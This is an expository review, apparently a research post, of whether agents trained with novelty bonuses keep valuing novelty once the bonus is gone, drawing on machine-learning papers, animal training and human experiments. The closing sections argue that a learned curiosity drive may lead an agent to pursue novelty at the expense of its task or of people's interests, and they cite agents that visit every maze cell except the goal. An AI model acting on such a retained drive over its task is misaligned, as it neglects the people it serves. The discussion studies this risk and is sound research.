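Zisselman and colleagues used the frozen explorer in a method called ExpGen. They trained ten separate networks on the game's reward. At test time, the agent follows these networks when enough of them choose the same action (six of the ten in Maze). Otherwise, the exploration policy takes over for a few steps to try to reach a state where the networks agree again.

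With this method, agents solved 83 per cent of new mazes, compared with 66 per cent for the previous best method. The improvement depended on the exploration policy. When the experimenters replaced it with random actions, the average score on new mazes fell from 8.2 to 6.2 out of 10, close to the 5.6 of an ordinary PPO agent.

So a frozen policy can keep a useful ability to explore. But in ExpGen, the agent follows its designer's rule for when to explore, and the networks trained on reward never received a bonus. ExpGen therefore doesn't show what a single policy would do if exploring reduced its reward.

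Zisselman and colleagues came closer in another experiment in the same paper, where they trained single policies on a weighted sum of the game's reward and the exploration bonus. The best of these policies outscored plain PPO on new mazes but did worse than ExpGen. Such a policy would suit the detour test well, since it was rewarded in training for both reaching the goal and visiting unfamiliar cells. However, the experiment measured only its score, and a lower score could come from time-consuming detours or from poorer navigation.

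### How the bonus affects what remains

Whether a frozen policy explores at all depends on what the bonus was doing late in training. Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, trained policies with memory on bonuses alone in three MiniGrid environments, then ran them without further learning in ten environments, seven of them new. Their own method, C-BET, pays a bonus of

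1 / (N(s′) + N(c))

where N(s′) counts visits to the new state and N(c) counts how often the agent has caused the same change in its surroundings. Opening a locked door is a rare change because the agent must first find the key, so it earns more than walking or bumping into a wall.

If the counts only grow, this bonus fades towards zero, and when every reward is zero, every policy is equally good. In one set of environments, policies trained this way ended up choosing almost at random among their seven actions, with an entropy of 0.99 on a scale where 1 is completely random. In the ten test environments, they completed the task in only 1.7 per cent of episodes. Freezing the policy at the end of training therefore preserved none of the good exploration the agent may have shown earlier.

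Resetting the counts at the start of every episode causes a different problem. Suppose the agent can go from its starting cell either to a dead end, where it must stay, or to a pair of cells it can move between. Alternating between two cells earns more than staying in one, so the agent never learns to visit the dead end. Parisi and colleagues instead reset the counts at random, on about one step in a thousand. With these resets, success in the ten test environments rose from 1.7 to 11.4 per cent.

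With more varied training environments, the frozen C-BET policy succeeded at least sometimes in all ten test environments. A policy trained on ordinary visit counts, without resets, succeeded mainly in familiar ones. Policies trained with random network distillation or the curiosity module did little better than random, because the prediction networks had learned to predict the simple grids before the policies learned to explore them. Parisi and colleagues found similar differences in a simulator of realistic indoor scenes. After training in one apartment, C-BET agents visited more than twice as many places in new scenes as agents trained with any other bonus.

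These policies had learned more than a memorized route, since they interacted with keys and doors in new layouts. But using keys and doors had earned large bonuses in training, so a fixed habit of using them could produce the same behaviour as a search for novelty.

One experiment shows how such a habit can form. In a noisy version of the training environment, a ball changed colour at random whenever the agent used the "drop" action, wherever the agent was. After training there, C-BET policies used that action on 12.8 per cent of steps, compared with 6.0 per cent after training without the ball. For policies trained on state counts with resets, the share rose from 5.6 to 22.2 per cent. The colour change had made the action rewarding during training, and the policies kept using it. The policies trained on state counts nevertheless became more successful in the test environments, because they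 also spent less time opening and closing doors.

Parisi and colleagues also added a task reward while keeping the explorer frozen. Their agent adds two scores for each action, one from the frozen explorer and one from a new network trained on the task, and uses the sum to choose. Suppose the explorer scores a side room 2 points above the exit. On the explorer's scores alone, the agent enters the side room 88 per cent of the time under the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities. If the task network then learns to score the exit 4 points above the side room, the explorer's scores stay the same, but the sum favours the exit by 2 points and the agent enters the side room 12 per cent of the time.

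This design guarantees that some preference for exploring survives, because nothing ever updates the explorer. Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that exploration may conflict with a task, for instance when an interesting object is dangerous, and suggest fading the explorer's score in such cases. They did not test such a conflict, and neither Pathak and colleagues nor Zisselman and colleagues ran a detour test.

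### Learning to explore only when it helps

A designer may want exploration to survive only where it serves the task. In meta-learning, an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes HyperX, in which the policy receives the current state and an estimate of which task the agent is facing. The estimate serves as a memory because it changes with what the agent has seen.

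HyperX adds two bonuses during meta-training. One uses random network distillation to reward unfamiliar combinations of state and belief, so that the agent tries different ways of exploring a task. The beliefs are inaccurate early in training, so the other bonus rewards the agent for gathering data that improves them. In environments with sparse rewards, existing methods failed or learned to adapt poorly, while HyperX learned nearly Bayes-optimal strategies.

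A Bayes-optimal agent explores only when it expects the information to gain it more reward than it gives up by exploring. If HyperX had fully achieved its aim of training such an agent, the frozen policy would search rooms that might contain the goal and skip rooms that could not, even though a novelty bonus had helped to train it. Good exploration in a new task is therefore not enough to show that an agent values novelty for its own sake.

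The agent's memory also affects what a bonus can teach it. Malegaonkar and colleagues trained six network designs with and without episodic bonuses, with ten runs for each combination. In one task, the agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so the agent can find it by trial and error if it remembers its mistakes. The table shows the share of test episodes in which the agent succeeded:

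| Network | No bonus | With E3B |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 |

GRU and LSTM are older memory designs than the other three. The bonus led every network to try more steps, but only some could retain what those steps revealed. Increasing the bonus didn't make up for a weaker memory. Over a tenfold range of bonus weights, RetNet's success rate rose from 0.30 to 0.475, while GRU's fell from 0.175 to 0.133.

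The older designs did much better in a task where the agent only had to look at an object near the start and remember it until a later junction. Without a bonus, GRU and LSTM agents chose correctly 50% of the time, no better than guessing. With E3B, they chose correctly 92% and 98% of the time, respectively. Once the bonus had led them to look at the object, they learned from the task's reward to remember it. Agents without memory stayed at chance.

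Malegaonkar and colleagues tested the policies at intervals during training, while the bonus was still part of the reward, and mainly measured task success. When they also rewarded each step of progress along the invisible path, RetNet succeeded in 75 per cent of episodes without a bonus and 61 per cent with E3B. The agent may have kept exploring instead of completing the task, or the bonus may have interfered with learning the task, which is the researchers' explanation. Checking whether the agents that failed knew the path and left it anyway could distinguish between the two.

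### Novelty bonuses in language models

The same distinction applies to language models trained with novelty bonuses. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* compared such models by their scores on mathematics tests. A model can score higher because the bonus helped it discover better methods during training, even if it has no preference for unfamiliar methods afterwards. The scores therefore don't show what the trained model would give up for novelty, which is what a detour test measures.

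A language model has a kind of memory because it can read the earlier text in its context, so it could learn to try an approach it hasn't yet used in the current conversation. But some bonuses compare each answer with answers from other attempts, and the model has no information about which approaches those answers used unless they are in its context. Such a bonus can still make the model's answers more varied, or make it favour methods that were rare during training. After freezing, the model would keep favouring those methods even if they had since become common.

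For a detour test, an experimenter could give the frozen model problems that it reliably solves by a standard method, mention a second method that is equally reliable but takes twice as many words, and ask for the shortest correct solution. In half the trials, the context would contain a worked example of the longer method. A model that seeks novelty should choose the longer method more often when the example is absent, and more often than a model trained on the same problems without a bonus. If it chooses the longer method equally often with or without the example, it has only acquired a habit of using that method.

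## Novelty-seeking in animals and people after the reward stops

Animal trainers have rewarded animals only for new behaviour, then stopped the rewards and reported what the animals did next. Most of the machine studies have not done this.

### Porpoises rewarded for new tricks

In the early 1960s, trainers at Sea Life Park, an oceanarium in Hawaii, wanted to show audiences how the training of a new behaviour begins. They chose a different movement to reward in each of the four daily shows. A female named Malia soon began to offer movements that nobody had taught her, such as coasting across the tank on her back with her tail in the air. Pryor, Haag and O'Reilly (1969) repeated the procedure with an untrained young female, Hou. (Their title calls the animals porpoises, but both were rough-toothed dolphins.)

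Pryor and Chase (2014) report in *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior* that when Hou made a movement that wasn't part of normal swimming, the trainer blew a whistle during it and then gave her a fish. The plan was to reward a new type of movement in each session. Kuczaj and Eskelinen quote Pryor's rule that "only things which have not been previously reinforced are reinforceable". This is the strictest form of a lifelong novelty bonus, and an animal can follow the rule only if it remembers what has already earned a fish.

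Early on, when a leap stopped earning fish, Hou repeated one leaping and circling pattern 25 times in 12.5 minutes. On the 16th day, she became extremely active. She did one new flip 44 times and added three other movements the trainers had never seen from her. Training ended after a little over 30 sessions because her movements had become too complex for the trainers to tell apart.

Both animals kept producing new behaviour afterwards. Hou learned to leap over tank partitions to reach other porpoises, which captive porpoises very rarely do. Malia once jumped out of the water, slid across six feet of wet pavement and tapped a trainer on the ankle.

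These stories are weak evidence of a learned drive for novelty. Hou's leaps gained her company, and Malia's slide may have gained her attention. Both animals also took part in further creativity sessions, so the rewards for novelty had not ended permanently. No comparison animal received the same amount of training and fish without being required to do something new. Even during the experiment, the trainers sometimes had to reward old movements to keep Hou working. Holth (2012) argues in *The Creative Porpoise Revisited* that the original report leaves doubt about whether the trainers had reinforced novelty itself.

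The trainers also taught Hou to innovate on a signal. Yeater (2024) reports that a variety of species have since learned to respond to such a signal, and that several bottlenose dolphins invented behaviours in response. Learning to innovate on request need not make an animal seek novelty at other times.

### Pigeons that learn to vary

Page and Neuringer (1985) used a behaviour that is easier to measure. Their pigeons pecked sequences on a left and a right key and got food only if a sequence differed from the recent ones. The birds' sequences varied more under this rule than without it.

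A bird can satisfy such a rule without remembering anything. Suppose each sequence of four pecks must differ from the last three sequences, and 16 sequences are possible. A bird that pecks at random succeeds 82 per cent of the time, since (15/16)³ is 0.82. Neuringer's *Operant variability* calls responding random when the probability of a response doesn't depend on earlier responses. According to Galizio's *Mechanisms Underlying Reinforced Behavioral Variability*, Neuringer proposed in 1985 that pigeons may treat each peck as a random event, but the mechanism is still unclear. If he was right, the birds resemble the coin-tossing agent described earlier, which has no memory.

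When experimenters rewarded pigeons at different rates for varied and repeated four-peck sequences, the share of each type the birds produced followed those rates. We would expect this if the birds vary because of the food. It also suggests that they would vary less once repeating was rewarded more often, although that differs from a situation in which neither is rewarded.

### Withdrawing reward raises variability by itself

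The obvious test is to stop the food, a procedure psychologists call extinction, and see whether the birds keep varying. Unfortunately, animals that were never trained to vary also become more variable in extinction. Stahlman, Roberts and Blaisdell (2010) call this the best-established generalization about behavioural variation and cite studies of pigeons, rats and people, including Neuringer, Kornell and Olufs (2001), who found the increase in rats. According to Stahlman, Young and Blaisdell (2010), Page and Neuringer gave it a separate name, "respondent variability".

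The increase makes sense if the old behaviour has stopped working and a different one might work. Anselme and Güntürkün (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, regard it as part of an evolved strategy for surviving in unpredictable environments. The increase may also have contributed to Hou's new movements, because the trainers repeatedly stopped giving fish for movements they had just rewarded.

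A comparison group can separate the two effects. Its animals get food as often as the trained animals do, whether or not they vary their behavior, and then the experimenter stops the food for both groups. Suppose variability is measured on a scale where 1 is completely random, and that it rises from 0.90 to 0.95 in the trained group and from 0.50 to 0.70 in the comparison group (these numbers are invented). Training then accounts for at most 0.25 of the trained group's final 0.95, because the comparison group reached 0.70 without it. The experimenter couldn't have learned this from the trained group alone. The gap between the groups was 0.40 before the food stopped, but the narrowing doesn't prove that the training is wearing off, since the trained animals had almost no room to become more variable.

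While food continues, experimenters can control for the amount of reward more directly. One experiment held the overall chance of reward constant and changed only how much the animals had to vary their responses to earn it. The animals varied more when more variation was required. Feeding animals beforehand or delaying the reward changes how fast they respond but seems to have little effect on trained variability.

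Even a lasting difference between the groups would not show that the animals want what is unfamiliar, because they might have learned a habit of responding at random, which would satisfy the rule equally well.

### Dopamine as a novelty bonus

When an experimenter withdraws food, novelty may still act as a reward, because many animals seek out new things that have never earned them food. Gershman and Niv (2015) review the evidence in *Novelty and Inductive Generalization in Human Reinforcement Learning*. Rats learn to press a bar just to poke their heads into a new compartment. They give up food to press a lever that occasionally gives them something to look at, and they cross an electrified grid to reach something new. As in the detour test, these rats accept a disadvantage for novelty, but they may have been born with the preference.

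Animals can be just as strongly averse to novelty. Some go two or three days without eating when familiar food comes in an unfamiliar container.

Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Dopamine*, proposed how an inborn novelty bonus might enter learning. Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain. In the standard model, the firing of certain dopamine cells reports a prediction error:

δ = r + v(next) − v(now)

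Here r is the reward and v is the predicted total of future reward. This is the same kind of gap that the Q-learning update closes, but without discounting. In monkeys that had to press a lever for juice after a sound, the cells at first fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the cells fired at the sound instead. If an expected reward did not arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate.

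The cells also respond to new stimuli that predict no reward, which this model doesn't explain. Kakade and Dayan suggest that the signal includes bonuses as well as reward. They describe these bonuses as fictitious quantities added to rewards or to values to ensure exploration.

Adding novelty to a state's value would look different in a recording from adding it to the reward. Suppose a new light comes on, predicts nothing and goes off again. If novelty adds 0.5 to the value of the state with the light on, the prediction error δ is 0.5 when the light appears and −0.5 when it goes off. If novelty adds 0.5 to the reward instead, δ is 0.5 when the light appears, with no dip afterwards. Recordings sometimes show a short rise followed by a dip. When novelty is added to the value, the two errors cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, and *Dopamine Bonuses*, by Kakade and Dayan, calls this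 type of bonus non-distorting.

The proposal is an interpretation of cell recordings, so it doesn't establish that the signal makes animals explore. Gershman and Niv cite some further support from Wittmann and colleagues (2008), who found that a model with such bonuses could explain both brain activity and choices when the experimenters varied how new the cues were. If the proposal is right, withdrawing food from an animal is like removing one source of reward from an agent while its built-in novelty bonus continues.

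### The learned value of an untried option

Animals' responses to novelty also depend on experience. Rats that have received electric shocks approach new things less. Laboratory rats like novelty more than feral rats do, perhaps because fewer new things in a laboratory are harmful. Gershman and Niv propose that animals and people judge an untried option by how other options in the same setting have turned out.

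In their model, each option pays with its own probability. The probabilities in one setting cluster around a shared average b, and a number ρ sets how tightly. If the learner knew b, its estimate for an option that had paid R times in C tries would be

(R + ρb) / (C + ρ)

With b = 0.7 and ρ = 5, the shared average counts as much as five earlier tries, and an untried option has an estimated value of 0.7. If it then gives a reward once in five tries, its estimate falls to (1 + 3.5)/10, or 0.45.

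Gershman and Niv show that a simple prediction-error update gives exactly the same estimates if every option starts at b and the learning rate is 1/(C + ρ + 1). An optimistic starting value is therefore a belief about how rewarding options usually are in that setting.

The learner has to work out b from the options it has tried. Suppose b is either 0.25 or 0.75, with equal probability, so an untried option is worth 0.5. The learner tries two different options once each, and both give a reward. The odds in favour of 0.75 are now 9 to 1, so a third, untried option is worth 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. If neither had given a reward, the third option would be worth 0.30.

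#### Farming on other planets

Gershman and Niv tested the model on Princeton undergraduates who played interplanetary farmers, with crops as the options and planets as the settings. Most crops tended to yield rewards on fertile planets, but few did on infertile ones.

In the first experiment, 14 students saw one crop at a time, rated their "gut feeling" that it would make a profit, and then saw whether it did. The experiment had six planets with 60 trials each, and new crops kept replacing old ones. The ratings did not affect the outcomes, so a student could not gain information by rating a new crop highly. This design separates what people expect of a new crop from the value of learning about it.

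The better earlier crops had done on a planet, the higher the students rated a new crop there. Gershman and Niv compared their model with two others, one that started every crop at zero and one that started every crop at the same positive value. They fitted each model to five planets and tested it on the sixth. Their model predicted the ratings significantly better than both of the others. When the students had to choose between two familiar crops, they picked the better one 68 per cent of the time, so they hadn't simply merged all the crops on a planet into one.

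In the second experiment, 15 students chose between a reference crop, which they knew gave a reward half the time, and another crop, which was replaced with a new one every 9 to 19 trials. These other crops gave a reward 75 per cent of the time on fertile planets and 25 per cent of the time on infertile ones. Students completed 100 trials on each of 12 planets. Again, they chose a new crop at first sight more often when earlier crops had done better. They also explored bad crops less later on a planet, when they had more evidence about it.

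Even on poor planets, where earlier crops had yielded a reward only 20 per cent of the time, students still chose a new crop more than 40 per cent of the time. Gershman and Niv treat this remaining attraction to new crops as general optimism. It could also reflect the value of information, because a good new crop would have stayed available for several more trials.

Students in the first study were told that planets differ in fertility, so the results show that people use this kind of structure when they know about it, not that they discover it unaided. The students also learned to expect profit. Similarly, someone who orders an unfamiliar dish because the last five at that restaurant were good wants a good meal, and will stop ordering new dishes when they disappoint. The model implies the same, since in the example with two possible averages, the value of an untried option drops from 0.70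 to 0.375 if the next three new options fail.

### People in a random region

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, asked whether people keep exploring where there is nothing useful left to learn. Participants moved through 61 states, each shown as an image, by clicking one of three disks below it. Six of the images formed a path to a goal, and two were traps that led back towards the start. From the fourth image on the path, one disk led into a region of 50 images. In that region, one disk always led back to the path, and the other two led to another of the 50 images at random.

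This region resembles the version of the noisy-TV problem in which the agent holds the remote control. Participants didn't know the layout, and Modirshanechi and colleagues told them beforehand that they could not say whether the environment was random.

Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but everyone found the same goal each time because the chance of reaching another was about one in a hundred million. The goal's value differed between participants, so those who had found 2 francs had a reason to look for something better, while those who had found 4 francs did not.

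The analysis covered 57 people. The less their goal was worth, the longer they searched after first finding it and the more time they spent in the random region. The 2-franc group's search didn't get shorter over the remaining four rounds. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random region. When asked to draw a map at the end, 30 of the 57 correctly drew the whole path from the traps to the last image before the goal, so most participants were not simply lost.

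Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted four learning algorithms to the choices. All four learned to value money. Three also learned a separate value for an intrinsic reward and added the two values when choosing, much like Morere and Ramos's agents.

| Algorithm | Source of exploration | Pull of the random region over time |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | reward for states seen rarely so far | persists |
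| Surprise | reward for outcomes that were unlikely given the last state and action | persists |
| Information gain | reward for changes in the estimates of where actions lead | fades |
| No intrinsic reward | optimistic starting values for money | fades |

The novelty reward is −log(p), where p is the share of past steps spent in the state. An image on the path that accounts for a tenth of the steps would give a reward of 2.3, while an image in the random region that accounts for a hundredth would give 4.6. Each image in the region stays relatively rare because visits there are spread over 50 images.

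The researchers fitted each algorithm to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty algorithm described most participants best, with information gain second, and ranked first in each of the three groups. It also came closest to reproducing 43 summary statistics of the participants' behaviour. It predicted over 40 per cent of individual choices in the first round and over 60 per cent in the last, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

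The fourth algorithm is a version of the leftover-optimism explanation, in which people explore only because their initial optimism hasn't worn off. Its poorer fit suggests that people's exploration involves something more like a bonus that continues.

That conclusion depends on the algorithms in the comparison. The novelty-based algorithm had 27 adjustable parameters and the one without intrinsic reward had 19, although testing them on people whose data were not used for fitting limits the advantage of the extra parameters. Modirshanechi and colleagues call their model a summary of the data and do not claim it is the process in people's heads. They excluded four people, three of them from the 4-franc group, who took more than three times their group's average number of steps. The researchers took the high step counts as a sign of inattention, but the exclusions may have removed some of the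 keenest explorers.

Exploring took the participants time but cost them no money, so this was a mild detour test. No one had trained them to seek novelty, so any preference they had for it predated the study.

### What carries over to artificial agents

A network with memory could also learn the rule in Gershman and Niv's model if it trained in many settings, some rich in good options and others poor. Once its weights were frozen, it could still raise or lower the value of untried options during an episode, because it would keep the running average in its memory. A policy without memory could learn only how rewarding untried options were on average in training.

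Extinction in animals is harder to compare with a frozen policy, because animals never stop learning. It resembles the case where the bonus ends but training continues. But extinction doesn't simply erase what the animal learned. Anselme and Güntürkün list several ways extinguished behaviour comes back, such as after a delay or in a different place. An animal that has stopped varying its behaviour may therefore still have the habit of varying it.

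The extinction confound can also affect machines while they are still training. Some of the policies that Parisi and colleagues trained ended up choosing almost at random once their bonus had faded, which an observer might mistake for exploration.

A rat that seeks novelty after its food stops may be acting on an inborn bonus that no experimenter can switch off. Artificial agents are easier to study in this respect because the experimenter knows every reward a network received and can train an identical copy from the same starting weights without the novelty bonus.

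## What this implies for generalized instrumental value

A network trained on many games in which keys open doors may learn to value any key, even in a new game with no locked doors. A feature has generalized instrumental value when a network values it in new situations because it led to reward in many past ones. Unfamiliarity could also gain value this way.

The argument that a novelty bonus can leave an agent with a lasting taste for novelty has five premises:

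1. Visiting unfamiliar states helps on many tasks.
2. The agent receives the bonus for a visit whether or not the visit helps.
3. The trained network can recognize unfamiliarity.
4. Training ties value to unfamiliarity itself, not to particular places.
5. The tie outlasts the bonus.

If all five hold, the agent will attach some value to novelty in situations where novelty doesn't lead to more reward. Whether it acts on that value depends on how much reward it would give up. In the earlier detour example, the unvisited room would have to add more than 0.08 to the value of the detour.

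The argument holds without the first premise, because an agent that receives a bonus for novelty can learn to value novelty even if it never helps. But the first premise explains why designers add the bonus, and why an agent might come to value novelty without a bonus.

### Where seeking novelty helps

Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, simulated agents in randomly generated mazes, most with 100 states. Some mazes had a "sink", a room that is easy to enter from everywhere, and some had a "source", a room with exits to many distant places. In others, one room moved the agent partly at random. Each agent sought one of six intrinsic rewards.

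Across 135 kinds of maze, agents seeking information gain were the best at finding every state and at learning where each action leads. Agents seeking novelty were the best at spreading their visits evenly. The researchers then placed an extrinsic reward in the mazes and measured how long the agents took to reach it:

| When the reward appears | Best single intrinsic reward |
|---|---|
| From the start, in an unknown place | information gain |
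| After 2,000 steps, with its location announced | information gain |
| After 2,000 steps, unannounced | novelty |

A mix of three parts information gain to one part novelty came close to the best result in all three cases.

How well novelty led agents to new states depended heavily on the shape of the maze. In mazes with a sink, novelty worked best, because agents seeking surprise or information gain tried every action and kept falling into the sink. But when the researchers changed a maze from a single line of states into a branching tree, novelty went from one of the best rewards to one of the worst. A novelty-seeking agent can miss whole branches because it sometimes prefers an action that it knows leads to a rarely visited state over an action it has never tried.

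These agents stored everything in tables and had perfect memory. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic objectives in agents that learn a model of their environment from images. Combining episodic and lifelong novelty gave the best transfer to new tasks, both immediately and after a little further training.

So the first premise holds for many tasks, as long as the agent still has something to find. It doesn't hold for tasks the agent already knows how to do, and novelty bonuses mostly didn't help in the easier Atari games.

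The usefulness of novelty also changes over an agent's life. Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues (2024), in *Can reinforcement learning model learning across development?*, studied agents that live for 100 choices among ten slot machines. Two systems contribute equally to each choice. One is a Q-learner that starts from scratch in every life. The other is a network trained over 500,000 lives, whose input includes the machines the agent has chosen but not the rewards they gave.

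The network learned to spread its choices over the machines early in life and then settle on one. A hand-written bonus for rarely tried machines kept encouraging exploration after exploration had stopped helping. Agents with the learned system earned 87.7 on average, against 72.9 with the hand-written bonus. That lead is hard to judge because the paper reports a standard error of 25.9 for the higher score, but its statistical test would require a much smaller error.

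### From a payment to a lasting tie

An ordinary reward bonus satisfies the second premise by design, because the agent receives it even if the visit leads to nothing useful. Designers can limit the harm with EIPO or potential-based shaping.

A policy needs memory to recognize that a state is unfamiliar, and that memory usually covers only the current episode. A frozen network is therefore more likely to retain a preference for states that are new in that episode than for states that are new relative to its whole past.

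The variety of the training determines whether it ties value to unfamiliarity or to particular places. In a second task, Sandbrink and colleagues made the same slot machine by far the best in every life. Nothing in this training required the network to explore, so it learned a fixed preference for that machine, favouring it from the first step and earning almost the maximum. When the payouts varied from life to life, no machine was consistently best, and the network learned a way of exploring instead.

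A lifelong bonus also discourages fixed preferences for places, because the bonus for any one place fades as the agent revisits it. But unfamiliar states often have other features that may be easier for a network to detect than novelty, such as doors and keys. A network can learn to value such a feature instead, and it will then look curious only while the feature and novelty occur together. Some of the policies that Parisi and colleagues trained kept using an action that had once changed a ball's colour.

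If the designer freezes the weights when the bonus ends, the network keeps whatever link it has between novelty and value. It may have none, since a fading bonus left some policies choosing almost at random. If training continues, the agent can unlearn the link by visiting unfamiliar states and finding no reward there. But by then the training environment may have no unfamiliar states left. The agent would get no direct evidence that novelty is no longer rewarded, although training on familiar states could still change how much it values novelty by accident, through the shared weights. It might therefore enter a new environment still valuing novelty.

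### Exploration learned without a bonus

A novelty bonus rewards novelty directly, so an agent that values novelty after training with one is not a pure case of instrumental value. An agent that learns to explore only because exploring has led to task reward is a purer case.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a language model in this way on two tasks. In one it chose among three slot machines, and in the other it crossed a grid with holes to reach a goal. The payouts or the grid stayed the same for a block of episodes and then changed. The model could read its earlier actions and rewards, so discoveries early in a block could help it later. A score of 0 matches random choices, and 1 matches an agent that already knows the answer:

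| Average episodes per block | Score on slot machines | Score on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

With blocks of 30, the model beat two standard exploration methods on the slot machines. When its memory shrank from 64 tokens of text to 32, its score fell from 0.547 to about zero.

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears without repetition or memory. The scores alone can't establish this, because an agent that kept exploring under those conditions would gain nothing from it and also score about zero. The record of where the agents went is more direct evidence. In the grid, they covered a wide area in the early episodes and later kept mostly to paths to the nearest goal. Some found a goal early by chance and then stopped exploring. Others never found one, and some wasted many steps walking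 into walls.

One result suggests that such exploration need not come from valuing information. On the slot machines, the agents explored just as well when training ignored every reward after the current episode. Rentschler and Roberts think that the model's value estimates vary almost at random when it has little evidence, which leads it to try different machines. On the grid, however, ignoring later episodes lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.408.

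#### When exploring isn't worth the time

*Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) works out when an agent should explore at all. The agent chooses between a safe option that always gives a reward of 0 and an uncertain one. In each lifetime, the uncertain option's average reward is drawn from a bell curve centred on −1 with width σ. The larger σ is, the more often the uncertain option is better.

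Suppose the uncertain option's reward stays the same throughout a life, so one try reveals it. That try lowers the agent's total reward by 1 on average. With σ = 1, knowing the reward adds an average of 0.083 to each later choice, because the agent keeps the option only when its reward is above 0. Exploring is then worthwhile if the life lasts at least 14 choices. With σ = 0.5, positive rewards are so rare that the life would have to last at least 237 choices. If the reward also varies from try to try, the agent needs several tries to learn its average, and exploring is worthwhile even less often.

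Lange and Sprekeler then trained networks with memory on task reward alone, varying σ, the amount of noise and the length of life. The networks came close to the calculated strategies, exploring when it was worthwhile and otherwise always choosing the safe option. Near the boundary between these cases, some of the 1,000 networks trained on the same task explored and the rest never did. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) describes a similar result from the same work, in which agents with short lives should take small rewards that are easy to find, while those with long lives should explore.

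Such exploration usually stops once the agent has the information it was looking for. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* describes a network trained on slot machines whose payouts depend on one another. The network made one exploratory choice that earned no reward, then stopped exploring.

But a trained network can still start to explore where exploring can't help. To count exploratory choices, Lange and Sprekeler tested their networks on lives in which the uncertain option always had an average reward of −1. The networks that had learned to explore tried it anyway, then switched to the safe option after a few bad results. This is a small-scale example of generalized instrumental value, because the networks explored in a new situation after exploring had often led to reward in training.

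The correction works only if the new situation resembles training closely enough for the network to respond correctly to the evidence. Lange and Sprekeler warn that a strategy learned for one length of life may not suit another. An agent trained for long lives could keep exploring in a short one until it had no time left to use what it found.

### Does exploring require a drive?

Nate Soares, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that people tend to confuse three things:

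- curiosity as something people enjoy and value for its own sake
- curiosity as a drive that evolution gave them
- the behaviour that curiosity produces, such as investigating surprises

He accepts that a capable AI will have to notice what confuses it and keep investigating until it understands. But he denies that it must therefore value curiosity for its own sake, and he suspects that it won't. He compares this with survival. A robot that has to fetch coffee needn't fear death to avoid trucks, since it can't fetch anything if it's wrecked. He doesn't rule out that an AI will develop something like a drive to investigate, but he denies that its need to investigate proves it will.

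Lidayan and colleagues give an example of what exploring by calculation might involve. A caterpillar hatches on a weed where every meal is worth 21. Moving to a nearby bush carries a penalty of 5, and the bush has a 10 per cent chance of being a better source of food.

Suppose that a good bush gives 100 per meal and a bad one nothing, that moving back also gives a reward of −5, and that there is no discounting. If the bush is bad, the caterpillar gets −5, 0 and −5 over three steps instead of 21 each time, a loss of 73. If it is good, the caterpillar loses 26 on the first step and gains 79 on every later one. So exploring is worthwhile with ten steps left but not with nine. A caterpillar that could work this out wouldn't need a taste for new bushes, and it would stay on the weed near the end of its life.

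Readers of Soares's post disagreed about how far this applies. One long reply supports him with an argument from deep learning. On this account, networks learn whatever behaviour raises their reward, and exploration emerges only if the environment holds something to discover and the agent can remember it, use it and live long enough to benefit. Networks that share experience may not need individual curiosity, because each copy could keep acting on a different theory and all the copies could then learn from the ones that succeed.

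Another reader expects powerful AIs to have curiosity drives by default. This reader concedes that a superintelligent system could arrive at curious behaviour by planning, but argues that it must first become superintelligent, and that a curiosity drive is a very effective way to improve an agent's abilities.

*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) describes a problem that supports this objection to some extent. An agent can't tell whether exploring was useful until it knows how to use what it found, and it can't learn how to use it until it has explored. Training on task reward alone can therefore get stuck when a task needs complex exploration. The proposed solution, DREAM, uses a separate objective that rewards the agent for recovering only the information the task requires. Rentschler and Roberts avoided the problem by training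 their model on data from random actions, which work in small environments but would rarely reach a distant reward.

A stronger position is that designers will have to add a curiosity term to the reward to get capable agents, and that this term is a hazard. An agent that wants to satisfy its curiosity may do so at the expense of things people care about. On this view, designers might be able to remove the term once the agent is intelligent enough to seek information as a means to its other goals.

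This is compatible with much of what Soares claims, since a bonus may be necessary early in training even if the finished agent could explore perfectly well by calculation. The remaining disagreement is about what happens between those stages, because the network may have learned a preference for novelty that persists after the bonus is removed from the reward. One reader compares this to his fear of death, which he regards as a rough approximation that evolution built into him because dead animals can't reproduce. Learning this did not make the fear go away, and he would still prefer to live even if dying would help spread his genes.

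A more speculative suggestion is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, may value intrinsic rewards more than extrinsic ones. It is based on the observation that people often seem to value internal rewards at least as much as external ones, and it treats similar behaviour in an AI as a possible sign of AGI. But such behaviour is poor evidence of general intelligence, because simple agents already pursue intrinsic rewards at the expense of their task, as when an agent visits every reachable cell of a maze except the goal.

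### How a small reward for a means can mislead an optimizer

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even slightly valuing a means as an end can make an agent behave as badly as possible. A mild preference for novelty may therefore be harmful even if the agent values the task's reward much more.

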